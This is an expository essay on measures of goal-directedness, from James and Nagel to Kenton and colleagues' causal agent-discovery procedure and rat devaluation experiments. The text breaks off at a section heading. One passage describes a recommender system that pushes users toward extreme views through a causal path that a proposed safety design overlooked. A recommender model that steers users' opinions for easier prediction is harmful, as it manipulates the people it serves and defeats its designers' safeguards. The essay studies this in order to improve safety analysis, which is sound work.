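# Intervention-based and optimality-based measures of goal-directedness

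## What it means to vary the means to a fixed end

A system is goal-directed when its behaviour tends toward some end, as when a bird builds a nest, a missile follows an aircraft, or a person walks to the shops. Philosophers and biologists have long disagreed about what goal-directedness is and whether plants or machines can have it. One old answer, called the means-variability condition here, is that a system with a goal would use different means in different circumstances to reach the same end. Researchers who study artificial agents have since proposed formal measures of goal-directedness, most of which fall into two families. Intervention-based measures test whether behaviour adapts when someone changes the environment. Optimality-based measures score how well the behaviour fits the hypothesis that the system is maximising some quantity. One could argue that either family makes the old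 condition exact, but the condition has more than one meaning.

The best-known statement of this idea comes from the psychologist William James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890. Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against it for ever and never go round the edge. Romeo also moves straight toward Juliet if nothing stands in his way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds a way round. James draws the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog rising through water beneath an upturned jar. The bubbles lodge under the glass, while the frog explores, goes back down, finds the rim and gets out. The lover has a fixed end and can change his path indefinitely, whereas the filings have a fixed path that leads to the end only if nothing happens to block it.

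James wanted a mark of mind, not just of having a goal, and he described how physiologists already used the varying of means to a fixed end as one. If acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is cut off, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that no mere mechanism would do this, since the trigger for one barrel of a shotgun does not fire the other barrel when the first is empty. James reported the argument without endorsing it, and some of his own observations count against it. Sometimes the stump moves through the air without reaching the acid, and the wiping can be so regular that he compared it to the movements of a jumping-jack. He also noticed that a blink, a hand thrown out in a fall and a run for a departing train all suit their occasions equally well. An onlooker therefore cannot tell a reflex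 from a deliberate act by its appropriateness alone, and has to know what would happen if the circumstances were different.

### From a list of marks to a definition

The biologist E. S. Russell (2018), in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, an abridged chapter from his book of 1945, drew up a list of marks that makes no reference to conscious purpose:

- Action stops once the organism reaches the goal.
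- If the organism does not reach the goal, action usually continues.
- The action may vary. Other methods may replace one that fails, or make up for one that is weak.
- The organism can reach the same goal in different ways and from different beginnings, so the end state is more constant than the route.
- Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

Russell thought these held normally, not always. One of his examples is *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that lives in a tube. When irritating particles stream over it, it bends away. If that fails, it reverses the beat of its cilia, then contracts into the tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off, though the reversal sometimes comes before the bending. A dung beetle that has lost its hind legs pushes its ball with its middle legs and the stumps, and if it loses the middle legs too, it also uses the end of its abdomen. But the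 range of means is narrow even in a good case like this, since a beetle that has lost only its forelegs is helpless.

We can test whether behavior stops once its goal is reached by supplying the goal from outside. An overturned beetle stops struggling when someone gives it an object to cling to. A rabbit that has lost blood normally makes new red cells, but if a transfusion quickly replaces the lost blood, its marrow makes no extra cells. Persistence is weaker evidence. Sparrows rebuilt their nest in Russell's roof-gutter each time someone cleared it away, and a flicker (a kind of woodpecker) laid 71 eggs in 73 days as a collector kept removing them. These birds repeated the same behavior, which a completely fixed routine would also produce.

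Philosophers then tried to turn such lists into definitions, but their terms shifted in meaning. Wesley Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, credits R. B. Braithwaite with two notions. "Plasticity" means that an agent has more than one way to the goal and tries another when one fails. "Variancy" means that it can succeed under a wide range of initial and background conditions, as a homing torpedo does in different seas. Daniel Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, also builds on Braithwaite but uses "plasticity" for success from many starting points. He takes "persistence" from the philosopher Ernest Nagel for finding another route past an obstacle. His example is a rat that can reach food at the centre of a maze from any entrance and takes another passage if someone blocks one. Salmon's "plasticity" is therefore mostly Kodaj's "persistence", and neither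 term refers to dogged repetition like that of the sparrows.

Nagel's definition is the most exact of the older ones. As Matthew Tugby reconstructs it in *Teleology*, it concerns a system in some state G and the parts whose condition affects whether the system stays in G. Nagel calls a change in one part a primary variation if it would take the system out of G when the other parts stayed the same. The system is directively organised toward G if the other parts respond to such a variation by changing so that the system stays in G or moves back toward it. The wider the range of variations it can compensate for, the more directively organised it is. Nagel's example is mammalian blood, which stays about 90 per cent water because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, each at a rate that depends on the current concentration.

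A marble in a bowl also seems to qualify, because it rolls back to the bottom whichever way it is pushed. Nagel did not want to count the marble, so he added that the variables governing the system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. He explained this with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because an engineer, not a law of nature, connected the two. The laws of motion do connect the marble's displacement to the force that returns it, so those variables are not independent.

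In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Mark Bedau considers five ways of making this requirement precise and rejects them all. If it means only that two independent variables govern the system, then a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because local temperature changes the band's length. If it means that there are two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies. If the restoring forces must also work in coordination, the kidneys and muscles fail, since each responds to the blood and not to the other. Requiring disturbing and restoring forces to be independent excludes nearly every regulator, because a regulator's job is to balance one against the other. Nagel's final revision made an exception for a balance that the system itself brings about, as the hitched governor does. But a bowl also brings about a balance, which can be abolished by smashing the bowl,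 so the marble in the bowl qualifies again. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work and that goals have to do with what is good.

That conclusion depends heavily on everyone's certainty that the marble has no goal. Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that writers in this debate assumed they knew which things were goal-directed and used those judgments as their data, and he doubts that they were entitled to. Tugby raises the possibility of counting the marble as goal-directed, but only to the lowest degree. Kodaj gives a different and probably better reply, which is that the marble is not persistent. If we fix barriers to the inside of the bowl, so that it resembles a maze, the marble gets stuck where the rat would go round. This is the same kind of test as the one with the card and the magnet. A system can cope with a shove and not with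 a barrier, so a verdict on the marble depends on which disturbances someone tries.

### Desire and the knee-jerk

The condition has a second use in the philosophy of mind. On a dispositional view of desire, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. Without further conditions, this view covers too much. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, so a person with healthy nerves is disposed to kick, even if they don't want to. Nagel had used the same reflex against the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved programme guides it. As Patrick Suppes (2012) recounts in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel objected that a programme controls the knee-jerk but the knee-jerk lacks persistence. If the leg is strapped down, no other movement takes its place. Someone who wants to kick a ball and finds one leg strapped down will use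 the other leg or undo the strap.

In dispositional theories, the relevant disposition is therefore to do whatever would bring about the end, or whatever the person believes would, rather than to make one particular movement. Kodaj's definition of a goal is similar but leaves out belief: a thing's goal is to reach a state if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach that state. He also answers an objection from Israel Scheffler. If a rat always defecates after feeding, its behaviour leads to both results equally reliably, so the definition seems to make both goals. Watching the rat in its usual surroundings can't settle the matter, so Kodaj proposes preventing one result and seeing whether the rat still achieves the other.

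### Three readings of one condition

Most of these writers treat varying the means as a single idea. In a recent restatement, *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama still put two versions side by side, requiring action that compensates for perturbations "or deploys alternative strategies". The condition could mean at least three different things.

*Variation with circumstances* means that the system reaches the same end from different starting points by different routes. A gunner who sets the right elevation for each distance meets this requirement, even though the shell cannot correct its course after firing.

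A system shows *recovery from disturbance* if it returns to a path to the end after something pushes it off course or blocks it. The rat in the maze does this, but the shell does not.

*Sensitivity to what actions bring about* is more demanding. It requires that if a different action came to produce the end, the system would take that action instead. Some philosophers centre their accounts on this kind of dependence. In *The Teleological Explanation of Action* (1991), Rowland Stout treats actions as produced by a process that adapts its results to whatever is in fact practically rational. *Mechanism and purpose* (2012) bases teleological explanation on an invariant relation between the goal and the means to it, and mechanical explanation on an invariant relation between the mechanism and its effect.

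An experiment by D. A. Macfarlane, which Gary Cziko describes in *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, comes close to testing this sensitivity. Rats learned to swim through a maze to food. Macfarlane then put in a raised floor so that the rats had to wade, which changed both the movements they needed and the sensations along the way. After a single run the rats did as well as before, so they had not merely learned a chain of swimming strokes.

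The headless frog is harder to classify. After the amputation, moving the right leg no longer removes the acid, and the frog uses the left leg instead. This suggests that the frog is sensitive to what its actions bring about, but the acid also keeps burning after the stump fails to remove it, so a built-in rule such as "if the irritation continues, use the other leg" would produce the same behaviour. The same doubt applies to *Stentor*, whose recovery could also come from a list of fallback responses fixed in advance.

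A shower illustrates what such a rule can and cannot do. Suppose a bather follows a fixed rule: turn the tap one notch left if the water is too cold, turn it one notch right if it is too hot, and otherwise leave it alone. The rule works whether the water starts icy or scalding, which is variation with circumstances. It also restores the temperature after someone flushes a toilet, which is recovery from disturbance. But if a plumber swaps the hot and cold pipes, turning left makes cold water colder, and the bather keeps turning left. Turning right would now warm the water, but a bather who sticks to the rule never does so. A governor connected backwards would fail in the same way, and so would a thermostat, as later comparisons will show.

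An ordinary bather would also turn the wrong way at first, then notice and reverse, so a fair test has to give the system some chance to find out about the change. A fixed rule can pass this test if the card is longer and includes the instruction "if turning left made it colder, turn right from now on". A fixed rule fails only when neither its inputs nor its memory of them contain information about what its actions now do.

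### The vocabulary of the measures

The formal measures describe cases like this one with a few standard terms. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Here, the policy is the card. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the system is supposed to favour. If *x* is the number of degrees by which the water is too hot (negative when it is too cold), a natural utility function for a bather is −|*x*|, which is zero at the right temperature and falls as the water gets further from it in either direction.

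A *causal graph* is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The graph for the shower has three variables: the current temperature, the turn of the tap, and the next temperature. An arrow runs from the current temperature to the turn of the tap, because the bather responds to the water. Another runs from the turn of the tap to the next temperature, because the tap changes the water. A third runs directly from the current temperature to the next, because the new temperature also depends on the old one.

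Each arrow has a rule behind it. Let *a* be +1 for a notch to the left, −1 for a notch to the right and 0 for no turn, and suppose each notch is worth one degree. The next temperature is then *x* + *ka*, where *k* is +1 with normal pipes and −1 with swapped ones. Starting from *x* = −3, following the card changes the temperature to −2, −1 and 0 if *k* is +1, and to −4, −5 and −6 if *k* is −1. A variable like *k*, which stands for the rule linking another variable to its causes, is called a *mechanism variable*. The policy is the value of the tap's mechanism variable.

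An *intervention* sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside, and the other rules may or may not change in response. Flushing the toilet intervenes on the temperature, and swapping the pipes intervenes on *k*. Recovery from disturbance concerns what happens after interventions like the flush, while sensitivity to what actions bring about concerns whether the policy itself changes when *k* does.

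The *test distribution* is the range of situations, with their frequencies, over which someone computes a measure, and it can have a large effect on the verdict. If it contains only showers with normal pipes, the card gives the turn that makes −|*x*| as high as possible at the next step, whatever the temperature. An optimality-based measure will then show a perfect fit between the bather's behaviour and the pursuit of comfortable water. If the distribution also contains showers with swapped pipes, the behaviour will not fit in those, because the best turn is the reverse of the one on the card. Intervention-based measures depend similarly on the choice of interventions. Someone who only ever flushes the toilet will see the bather's behaviour adapt, and will miss that it does not adapt when the pipes are swapped.

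You can't tell from a measure's family alone which version of the means-variability condition it tracks. That depends on what the measure varies and what it holds fixed, so each measure has to be checked individually.

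## The causal test: does the policy change when the effects of actions change?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes the measure closest to the third reading, sensitivity to what actions bring about. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

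Kenton and colleagues turn this definition into a series of experiments. An experimenter changes the causal rules of a system one at a time and records which other rules change in response. From this record, the experimenter can identify which variables are decisions and which are the ends those decisions serve.

### Two levels of variables

An *object-level variable* describes what happens on a single occasion, such as the turn of the tap in the shower or the next temperature. Each has exactly one mechanism variable, which is *k* for the next temperature and the policy for the turn of the tap. A *mechanised causal graph* has the usual arrows between object-level variables, an arrow from each mechanism variable to the object-level variable it governs, and sometimes arrows between mechanism variables.

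Arrows between mechanisms are unusual, because most causal modelling assumes mechanisms are independent. Countries differ in altitude, for example, but the law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same everywhere. A policy breaks this assumption if it depends on the effects of actions. An arrow runs from *k* to the policy if swapping the pipes leads a bather to adopt a new rule for the tap, but not if the bather sticks to the card.

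An intervention can come before or after a system settles on a policy, and Kenton and colleagues explain the difference with repeated trials. Suppose a mouse runs the same small maze many times and can revise its policy only between trials. If an experimenter shoves the mouse to the left on one trial, after it has settled on a policy, the mouse can't adapt its policy to the shove. This is a *post-policy* intervention, on an object-level variable. If the experimenter instead ices the floor for every trial, the mouse can learn about the ice and choose a new policy. This is a *pre-policy* intervention, on a mechanism variable. In the shower example, the shove corresponds to flushing the toilet and the ice to swapping the pipes.

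### A mouse on ice

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right (*D*). Because of the ice, its final position (*X*) is the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse's utility (*U*) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

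A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it moves as intended and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 for choosing left. In general, this chance is ½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½), so right is the better choice whenever *p* and *q* are both above ½ or both below ½.

| *p* (moves as intended) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Success from choosing right | Best choice |
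| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | right |

If the experimenter moves the cheese, so that *q* falls to 0.1, an informed mouse switches to the left. It also switches if *q* stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25. In the second case, only the effect of the mouse's action has changed.

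The last row shows why the experimenter should change one thing at a time. If both probabilities change together, the two effects cancel and the mouse keeps choosing right, as if it had noticed nothing. A small change can mislead in the same way. If *p* falls only to 0.6, choosing right still succeeds 58 per cent of the time, so even a fully informed mouse has no reason to switch.

### From experiments to a graph

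The first step is to find the arrows. To decide whether one runs from a variable *W* to a variable *V*, the experimenter fixes every other variable at both levels, sets *W* to one value and then another, and checks whether the distribution of *V* changes. If it changes for at least one pair of values and one setting of the other variables, the experimenter draws the arrow. Fixing the other variables prevents an effect that runs through a third variable from being mistaken for a direct one. The method works even when mechanisms influence each other in a loop, as the policies of two players in a game can.

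For the mouse, this step gives the object-level chain *D* → *X* → *U* and two arrows into the policy, one from the rule for the ice and one from the rule for the cheese. In a sense, both arrows run backwards in time. For example, the mouse slides after it chooses, but the rule for sliding influences the rule for choosing. Kenton and colleagues connect this with Garrabrant's informal description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past.

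The second step separates ends from means. The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. An arrow from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* is a *terminal edge* if it passes two checks:

- The mechanism of *V* still responds to the mechanism of *W* after the experimenter has stopped *W* from affecting anything else.
- The mechanism of *V* no longer responds to the mechanism of *W* after the experimenter has stopped *V* from affecting anything.

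The experimenter makes these cuts by changing mechanisms, so the system has a chance to learn about them.

The arrow from the cheese passes both checks. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so the first check requires no cut, and the mouse responds to *q*. For the second check, if someone carries the mouse to a random square regardless of what it chooses, its choice makes no difference and it stops responding to *q*. The arrow from the ice fails the first check. If the mouse's square no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, it doesn't matter where the mouse slides, and it ignores *p*.

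The second check excludes responses that serve no purpose. A damp climate may warp a wooden door and change how it moves when pushed, but this would happen even if the door led nowhere. The check also excludes a less obvious case, a mouse whose behaviour varies with its circumstances but not with the effects of its actions. This mouse heads for whichever side has held the cheese more often. It goes right when *q* is 0.9 and left when *q* is 0.1, so it behaves just like the informed mouse when only *q* changes. But if *p* falls to 0.25 while *q* is 0.9, it still goes right and succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. It would also keep following the cheese if someone carried the mouse to a random square every time, so its arrow from the cheese is not terminal.

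The last step labels the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge runs out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. In the original example, the mouse's choice is a decision, its position is a chance variable, and getting the cheese is its utility.

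### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure is correct under five assumptions:

1. If one links each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it affects, the resulting graph falls into separate pieces, one for each agent, and every piece contains at least one decision and one utility.
2. However the experimenter sets the mechanisms, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation where it has to decide.
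3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good policies for no reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges running into them.
5. The experimenter can replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule.

Their Theorem 1 states that, if these assumptions hold, the procedure recovers the true graph exactly, including its arrows, its decisions and utilities, and its division into agents.

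The following argument proves that it finds every decision. By the fifth assumption, the experimenter can take a path from a decision to a utility of the same agent and make each variable after the decision copy the one before it. The utility is then 1 if the agent chooses 1 and 0 if it chooses 0, so by the second assumption the agent chooses 1. If the experimenter inverts the utility's rule, the agent switches to 0, which shows that there is an arrow. If the experimenter now cuts off all the effects of the decision, every policy is equally good, and by the third assumption the agent stops switching, so the arrow is terminal.

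This guarantee covers only systems that already consist of ideal agents and mechanisms without a purpose, and the fourth assumption rules out anything but a decision passing the test. The theorem therefore can't show that whatever passes is an agent, which has to come from the definition. Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure will find a given decision, though it may then find false ones too. These conditions require that the model include the utility or a variable on the way to it, that this variable matter enough to shape behaviour, and that someone be able to change the best policy in a way the agent can respond to.

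The assumption about ties is probably the hardest for a real animal to meet. A mouse might keep running towards the cheese out of habit after learning that its choice no longer matters. The habit does the mouse no harm in the model, but the mouse would fail the second check, so cheese would not count as its end.

Kenton and colleagues give two cases that break the first assumption. In one, a robot helps a human whose utility it shares, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. In the other, an agent can affect its own payoff only through how another agent's policy responds to its own, and the procedure wrongly labels its decision as a chance variable. In both cases, they think the mechanised graph is right and only the labels are wrong.

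### Means and ends in the graph

The graph represents both halves of the means-variability condition. An arrow from the ice to the policy shows that the mouse would use different means if its actions had different effects. The terminal edge from the cheese identifies the end those means serve.

Terminal edges also systematize Kodaj's answer about the rat that always defecates after feeding. The experimenter breaks the link between feeding and defecating, then changes what the rat must do to get food. If the rat still adapts, food is an end in its own right. If breaking and restoring the link never affects what the rat does, defecating is not an end at all.

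Kenton and colleagues use the same kind of analysis to question a proposed safety measure for recommendation systems. Such a system might push users towards extreme views because their clicks are then easier to predict. Everitt and other researchers had suggested rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. An ordinary causal graph contains no path from the user's changed opinions to this reward, so the design looked safe. But if the designers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and therefore the reward and the policy. The system would be adapting to how its recommendations influence people, through a path that appears only among the mechanisms.

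### When a system fails but has the goal

A mouse that doesn't know about the ice will keep choosing right, however much it wants the cheese. Like the bather with swapped pipes, it needs a chance to learn about the change. An experimenter can tell a human about a change, but for other systems Kenton and colleagues rely mainly on repeated trials. Their example is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on the reward in the first, which depends on the rule for rewards. If a modeller leaves the first round out of the graph, this chain becomes a single arrow from the rule for rewards to the policy, so an arrow between mechanisms can represent ordinary learning. Repeated trials don't change the policy of a thermostat or a trained network with frozen weights, so both fail the test unless one counts the process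 that made them as part of the system.

Philosophers have run into a similar difficulty when defining dispositions by what an object would do. A live wire is disposed to pass current to any conductor that touches it. C. B. Martin imagined a device, known as a *fink*, that cuts the power at the instant of contact. With the device attached, no current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, yet the wire is live until then. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) applies this to goals with the example of a cat crouching at a mousehole to catch a mouse. If its owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, the cat would not catch the mouse, but catching a mouse is still its goal as it crouches.

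David Lewis tried to repair the definition of dispositions by requiring that the object keep the relevant inner properties long enough to respond. This handles finks but not *antidotes*, which leave the inner properties alone and block the result from outside. For example, a pile of uranium above the critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can absorb the radiation and prevent the reaction. *Mimickers* also remain a problem because they produce the result without the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if striking it made a noise that someone nearby hated enough to tear the dish apart.

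Finks, antidotes and mimickers can all make the mouse experiment give the wrong result. The new ice might frighten the mouse so badly that it loses its appetite (a fink), or fog might stop it from seeing where it slides (an antidote). In both cases, a mouse that wanted the cheese would fail the test. A mimicker would be someone who resets a clockwork mouse whenever the ice changes, so that the toy passes even though its owner did all the adapting.

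Tugby points out that adding the condition that nothing interferes makes the definition either impossible to state, because the list of obstacles has no end, or trivial, because it then means only that the system would reach its goal unless something stopped it. Requiring awareness carries the same risk, because if an experimenter can blame every failure on the system's ignorance, no result counts against the system having a goal. The best protection is to decide beforehand how many trials the system will get and what it will be able to observe. A failure then shows at least that the system cannot adapt its pursuit of the goal with that much experience.

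Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property, a kind of power, and that facts about what a system would do are only symptoms of it. On that view, the causal experiments provide evidence of goal-directedness but don't define it. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly criticises approaches that model agents from the outside, including *Discovering Agents*, on the grounds that predicting what a system will do does not explain the inner causes of its actions. This seems right, but it counts against the causal test only as an explanation of agency, because the means-variability condition itself concerns behaviour.

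Tugby takes another problem from Scheffler. The cat crouching at the mousehole would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so facts about what it would do seem to give its crouching two goals. The causal procedure doesn't remove this difficulty. The experimenter can set the mechanisms so that crouching brings cream and never a mouse. A cat that learned this would presumably crouch for the cream, and the procedure would then count cream as a utility. The procedure thus finds everything the cat would crouch for, not only what it is crouching for now. Starting from the cat's actual circumstances and changing only one thing would bring the result closer to its current goal. For example, blocking the mousehole would end the crouching, but emptying a bowl of cream in the next room would not.

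### Does the answer depend on the choice of variables?

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable is labelled a decision or an end depends on which other variables the model includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, someone builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its end. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it omits the readings, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the end. They consider all three descriptions reasonable.

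The same thing can happen with the mouse, but the result is more misleading. If the model omits the cheese, the mouse still reverses its choice when the ice changes, so the test identifies being in the right-hand square as its final goal. Someone would have to move the cheese to discover the mistake, and the model gives them no reason to do so.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw the much broader conclusion that agency can be attributed only relative to a frame, which fixes the system's boundary, the causal variables, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. They regard each of these choices as arbitrary and cite *Discovering Agents* to support the point about variables. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, similarly hold that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal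 model fits a system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of someone's perspective, when it should be an objective feature of the system.

The thermometer example supports a weaker claim than the one Abel and colleagues make. The three modellers ask different questions, but they can agree on the result of every experiment, because once they have chosen their variables, whether the policy changes depends on the world. Kenton and colleagues also restrict which variables can be chosen. They require a clear way to measure and set each variable, values that cover every possibility without overlapping, and no logical connections between variables. But many sets of variables meet these requirements, so the choice still affects which end the test identifies.

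Rajcic and Søgaard, whose main target is a different measure, ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The causal test can distinguish wanting cheese from wanting relief from hunger if the model includes both and the experimenter can vary one without the other, perhaps by using cheese that doesn't satisfy hunger. If a mouse that knows this no longer cares where the cheese is, its end was relief from hunger. The test can distinguish any two ends that someone has thought of and can separate, but no list of variables will include every possible end.

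### Is the line between the two levels arbitrary?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, raises the more technical objection that the earlier paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. Its example is a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it. If a modeller treats the cheese's position as an ordinary variable, the mouse follows one fixed policy and the procedure finds no agent. If the modeller treats the position as a mechanism, the same behaviour counts as a change of policy and the procedure finds an agent.

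The two models suit different experiments, which partly answers the objection. With repeated trials, a mechanism stays the same long enough for the system to learn about it, while an object-level variable can change from one trial to the next. But a long enough rule can account for any amount of learning, as with the bather whose card includes an instruction for swapped pipes. We can describe that bather as changing policy or as following a single policy with a memory. The third reading applies under either description, because it concerns what the bather would do if turning right started to warm the water. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for the labelling procedure than for the idea behind it. Before running the test, experimenters still have to state which facts stay constant within a trial, because otherwise they could choose the verdict afterwards.

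The example also doesn't show whether the mouse just follows the cheese, and relabelling can't settle this. To find out, someone would have to change what going left or right does.

### Yes or no, or a matter of degree

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the causal test gives only a yes or a no, whereas goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. The details of the procedure strengthen this objection. The procedure stops at the first pair of settings that makes a difference to the policy, so a system that adapts to one change in a thousand gets the same arrow as one that adapts to all of them. It also counts any change in the policy, whether or not the change is an improvement. A mouse that always picked the worse direction would reverse its choice as reliably as the ordinary mouse and produce the same graph, and only the assumption that agents maximise their utility excludes it.

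They instead propose a continuous score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on how well a utility function predicts behaviour. But one can also grade the causal test itself. Tugby mentions Manley and Wasserman's proposal that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. The corresponding score here would be the proportion of interventions after which the system ends up taking the best action. This score would resemble Nagel's degrees of directive organisation and would depend on a test distribution over interventions.

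Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, grade the definition differently. They divide it into three abilities, each with levels: acting towards an objective based on information, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relation changes. A robotic gripper can adjust its policy when one of its fingers becomes less responsive, while a human can also abandon a strategy and adopt a new kind. The levels are a useful vocabulary, but Miehling and colleagues assign them by judgement rather than experiment.

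MacDermott and colleagues also call the procedure theoretical rather than practical. Even the mouse model has six variables, which allow 30 possible arrows, and the experimenter may have to check each arrow under many settings of the other four variables. Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient methods of causal discovery and expect their approach to be most useful in software simulations, where interventions are easy to carry out.

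The most developed extension so far is *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which no longer treats utilities as variables in the graph. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, their utilities are logically connected, so nobody could change one without changing the other. The paper therefore defines a utility as a function of ordinary variables, such as the number of bicycles. A mechanism is then an agent, relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, if it responds as that standard allows under every setting of the other mechanisms. The main standard is maximising expected utility. This definition combines the two families of measures, since it requires optimal behaviour and checks for it under interventions. Under this definition, the perverse mouse does not count as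 an agent that seeks cheese, though it still counts as one that avoids it.

On this definition, anything is an agent relative to a constant utility function, because every policy is equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Read literally, the warped door still qualifies, because its behaviour changes with the climate and a constant utility function makes whatever it does optimal. The second check for terminal edges would exclude it.

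Kenton and colleagues also apply their procedure to actor-critic systems, a common design in machine learning. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks actions that the critic rates highly. The procedure identifies both as agents. The actor's goal is a high estimate from the critic, and the critic's goal is an accurate estimate. If someone changes what the actions lead to, the critic's policy changes, but the actor's does not as long as the critic's policy is held fixed. The whole system learns to obtain reward, although neither part has reward as its goal.

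Kenton and colleagues also drew a simpler graph with a single agent that pursues the reward, and they considered both graphs accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for this. They argue that the simpler graph is legitimate because it is a valid *causal abstraction* of the detailed one, meaning it leaves out detail but preserves the causal relations. This also partly answers the worry about arbitrary frames. Modellers may describe a system more or less finely, but they can merge its parts into one agent only if the simpler model still gives the right results when someone intervenes.

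## Perturbation tests on animals and on moving organisms

The causal test is easiest to run in software, but psychologists have used simpler interventions on live animals for decades to tell goal-directed actions from habits. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, call an action goal-directed if it rests on a belief that the action causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome. A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers because the response brought rewards there before, regardless of what it brings now. When a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food, the press could be either a goal-directed action or a habit, and the two look the same.

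There are two standard tests. In *outcome devaluation*, the experimenter makes the reward unattractive and checks whether the animal still works for it. In *contingency degradation*, the experimenter keeps the reward attractive but delivers it whether or not the animal acts.

### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, either sugar or grain pellets, and gave them the other kind free. They then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until the rats refused it. This was the food the rats had worked for in the experimental group, and the free food in the control group. When the researchers returned the lever, the experimental group pressed it less than the control group did. Both groups had been ill and had come to refuse a food,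 so neither fact explains the difference. A follow-up test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The lever delivered no pellets during the crucial test. If it had, a rat might have pressed out of habit, then stopped because the pellet it received now disgusted it. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now disgusting.

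Whether a rat passes depends heavily on its training. Earlier devaluation experiments had all failed, and all had used *interval* schedules, on which food becomes available after some time and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson used a *ratio* schedule, on which every press has the same chance of bringing food. In 1983, Dickinson and others compared the two schedules, matching the chance of food per press, and only the ratio-trained rats pressed less after devaluation. Perez and Dickinson attribute this to interval-trained rats seeing little connection between how much they press and how much they eat. Pressing twice as fast brings twice as much food on a ratio schedule, whereas on an interval schedule it soon brings hardly any more. But interval-trained rats did pass if they had trained with two levers that brought different foods.

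Long training doesn't always turn actions into habits either. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes an experiment in which Thrailkill and colleagues trained rats to press for pellets while a tone sounded. The rats pressed about 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most 10 times a minute outside it. Devaluing the pellets reduced their pressing after 4, 22 and even 66 training sessions.

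### Breaking the link between action and reward

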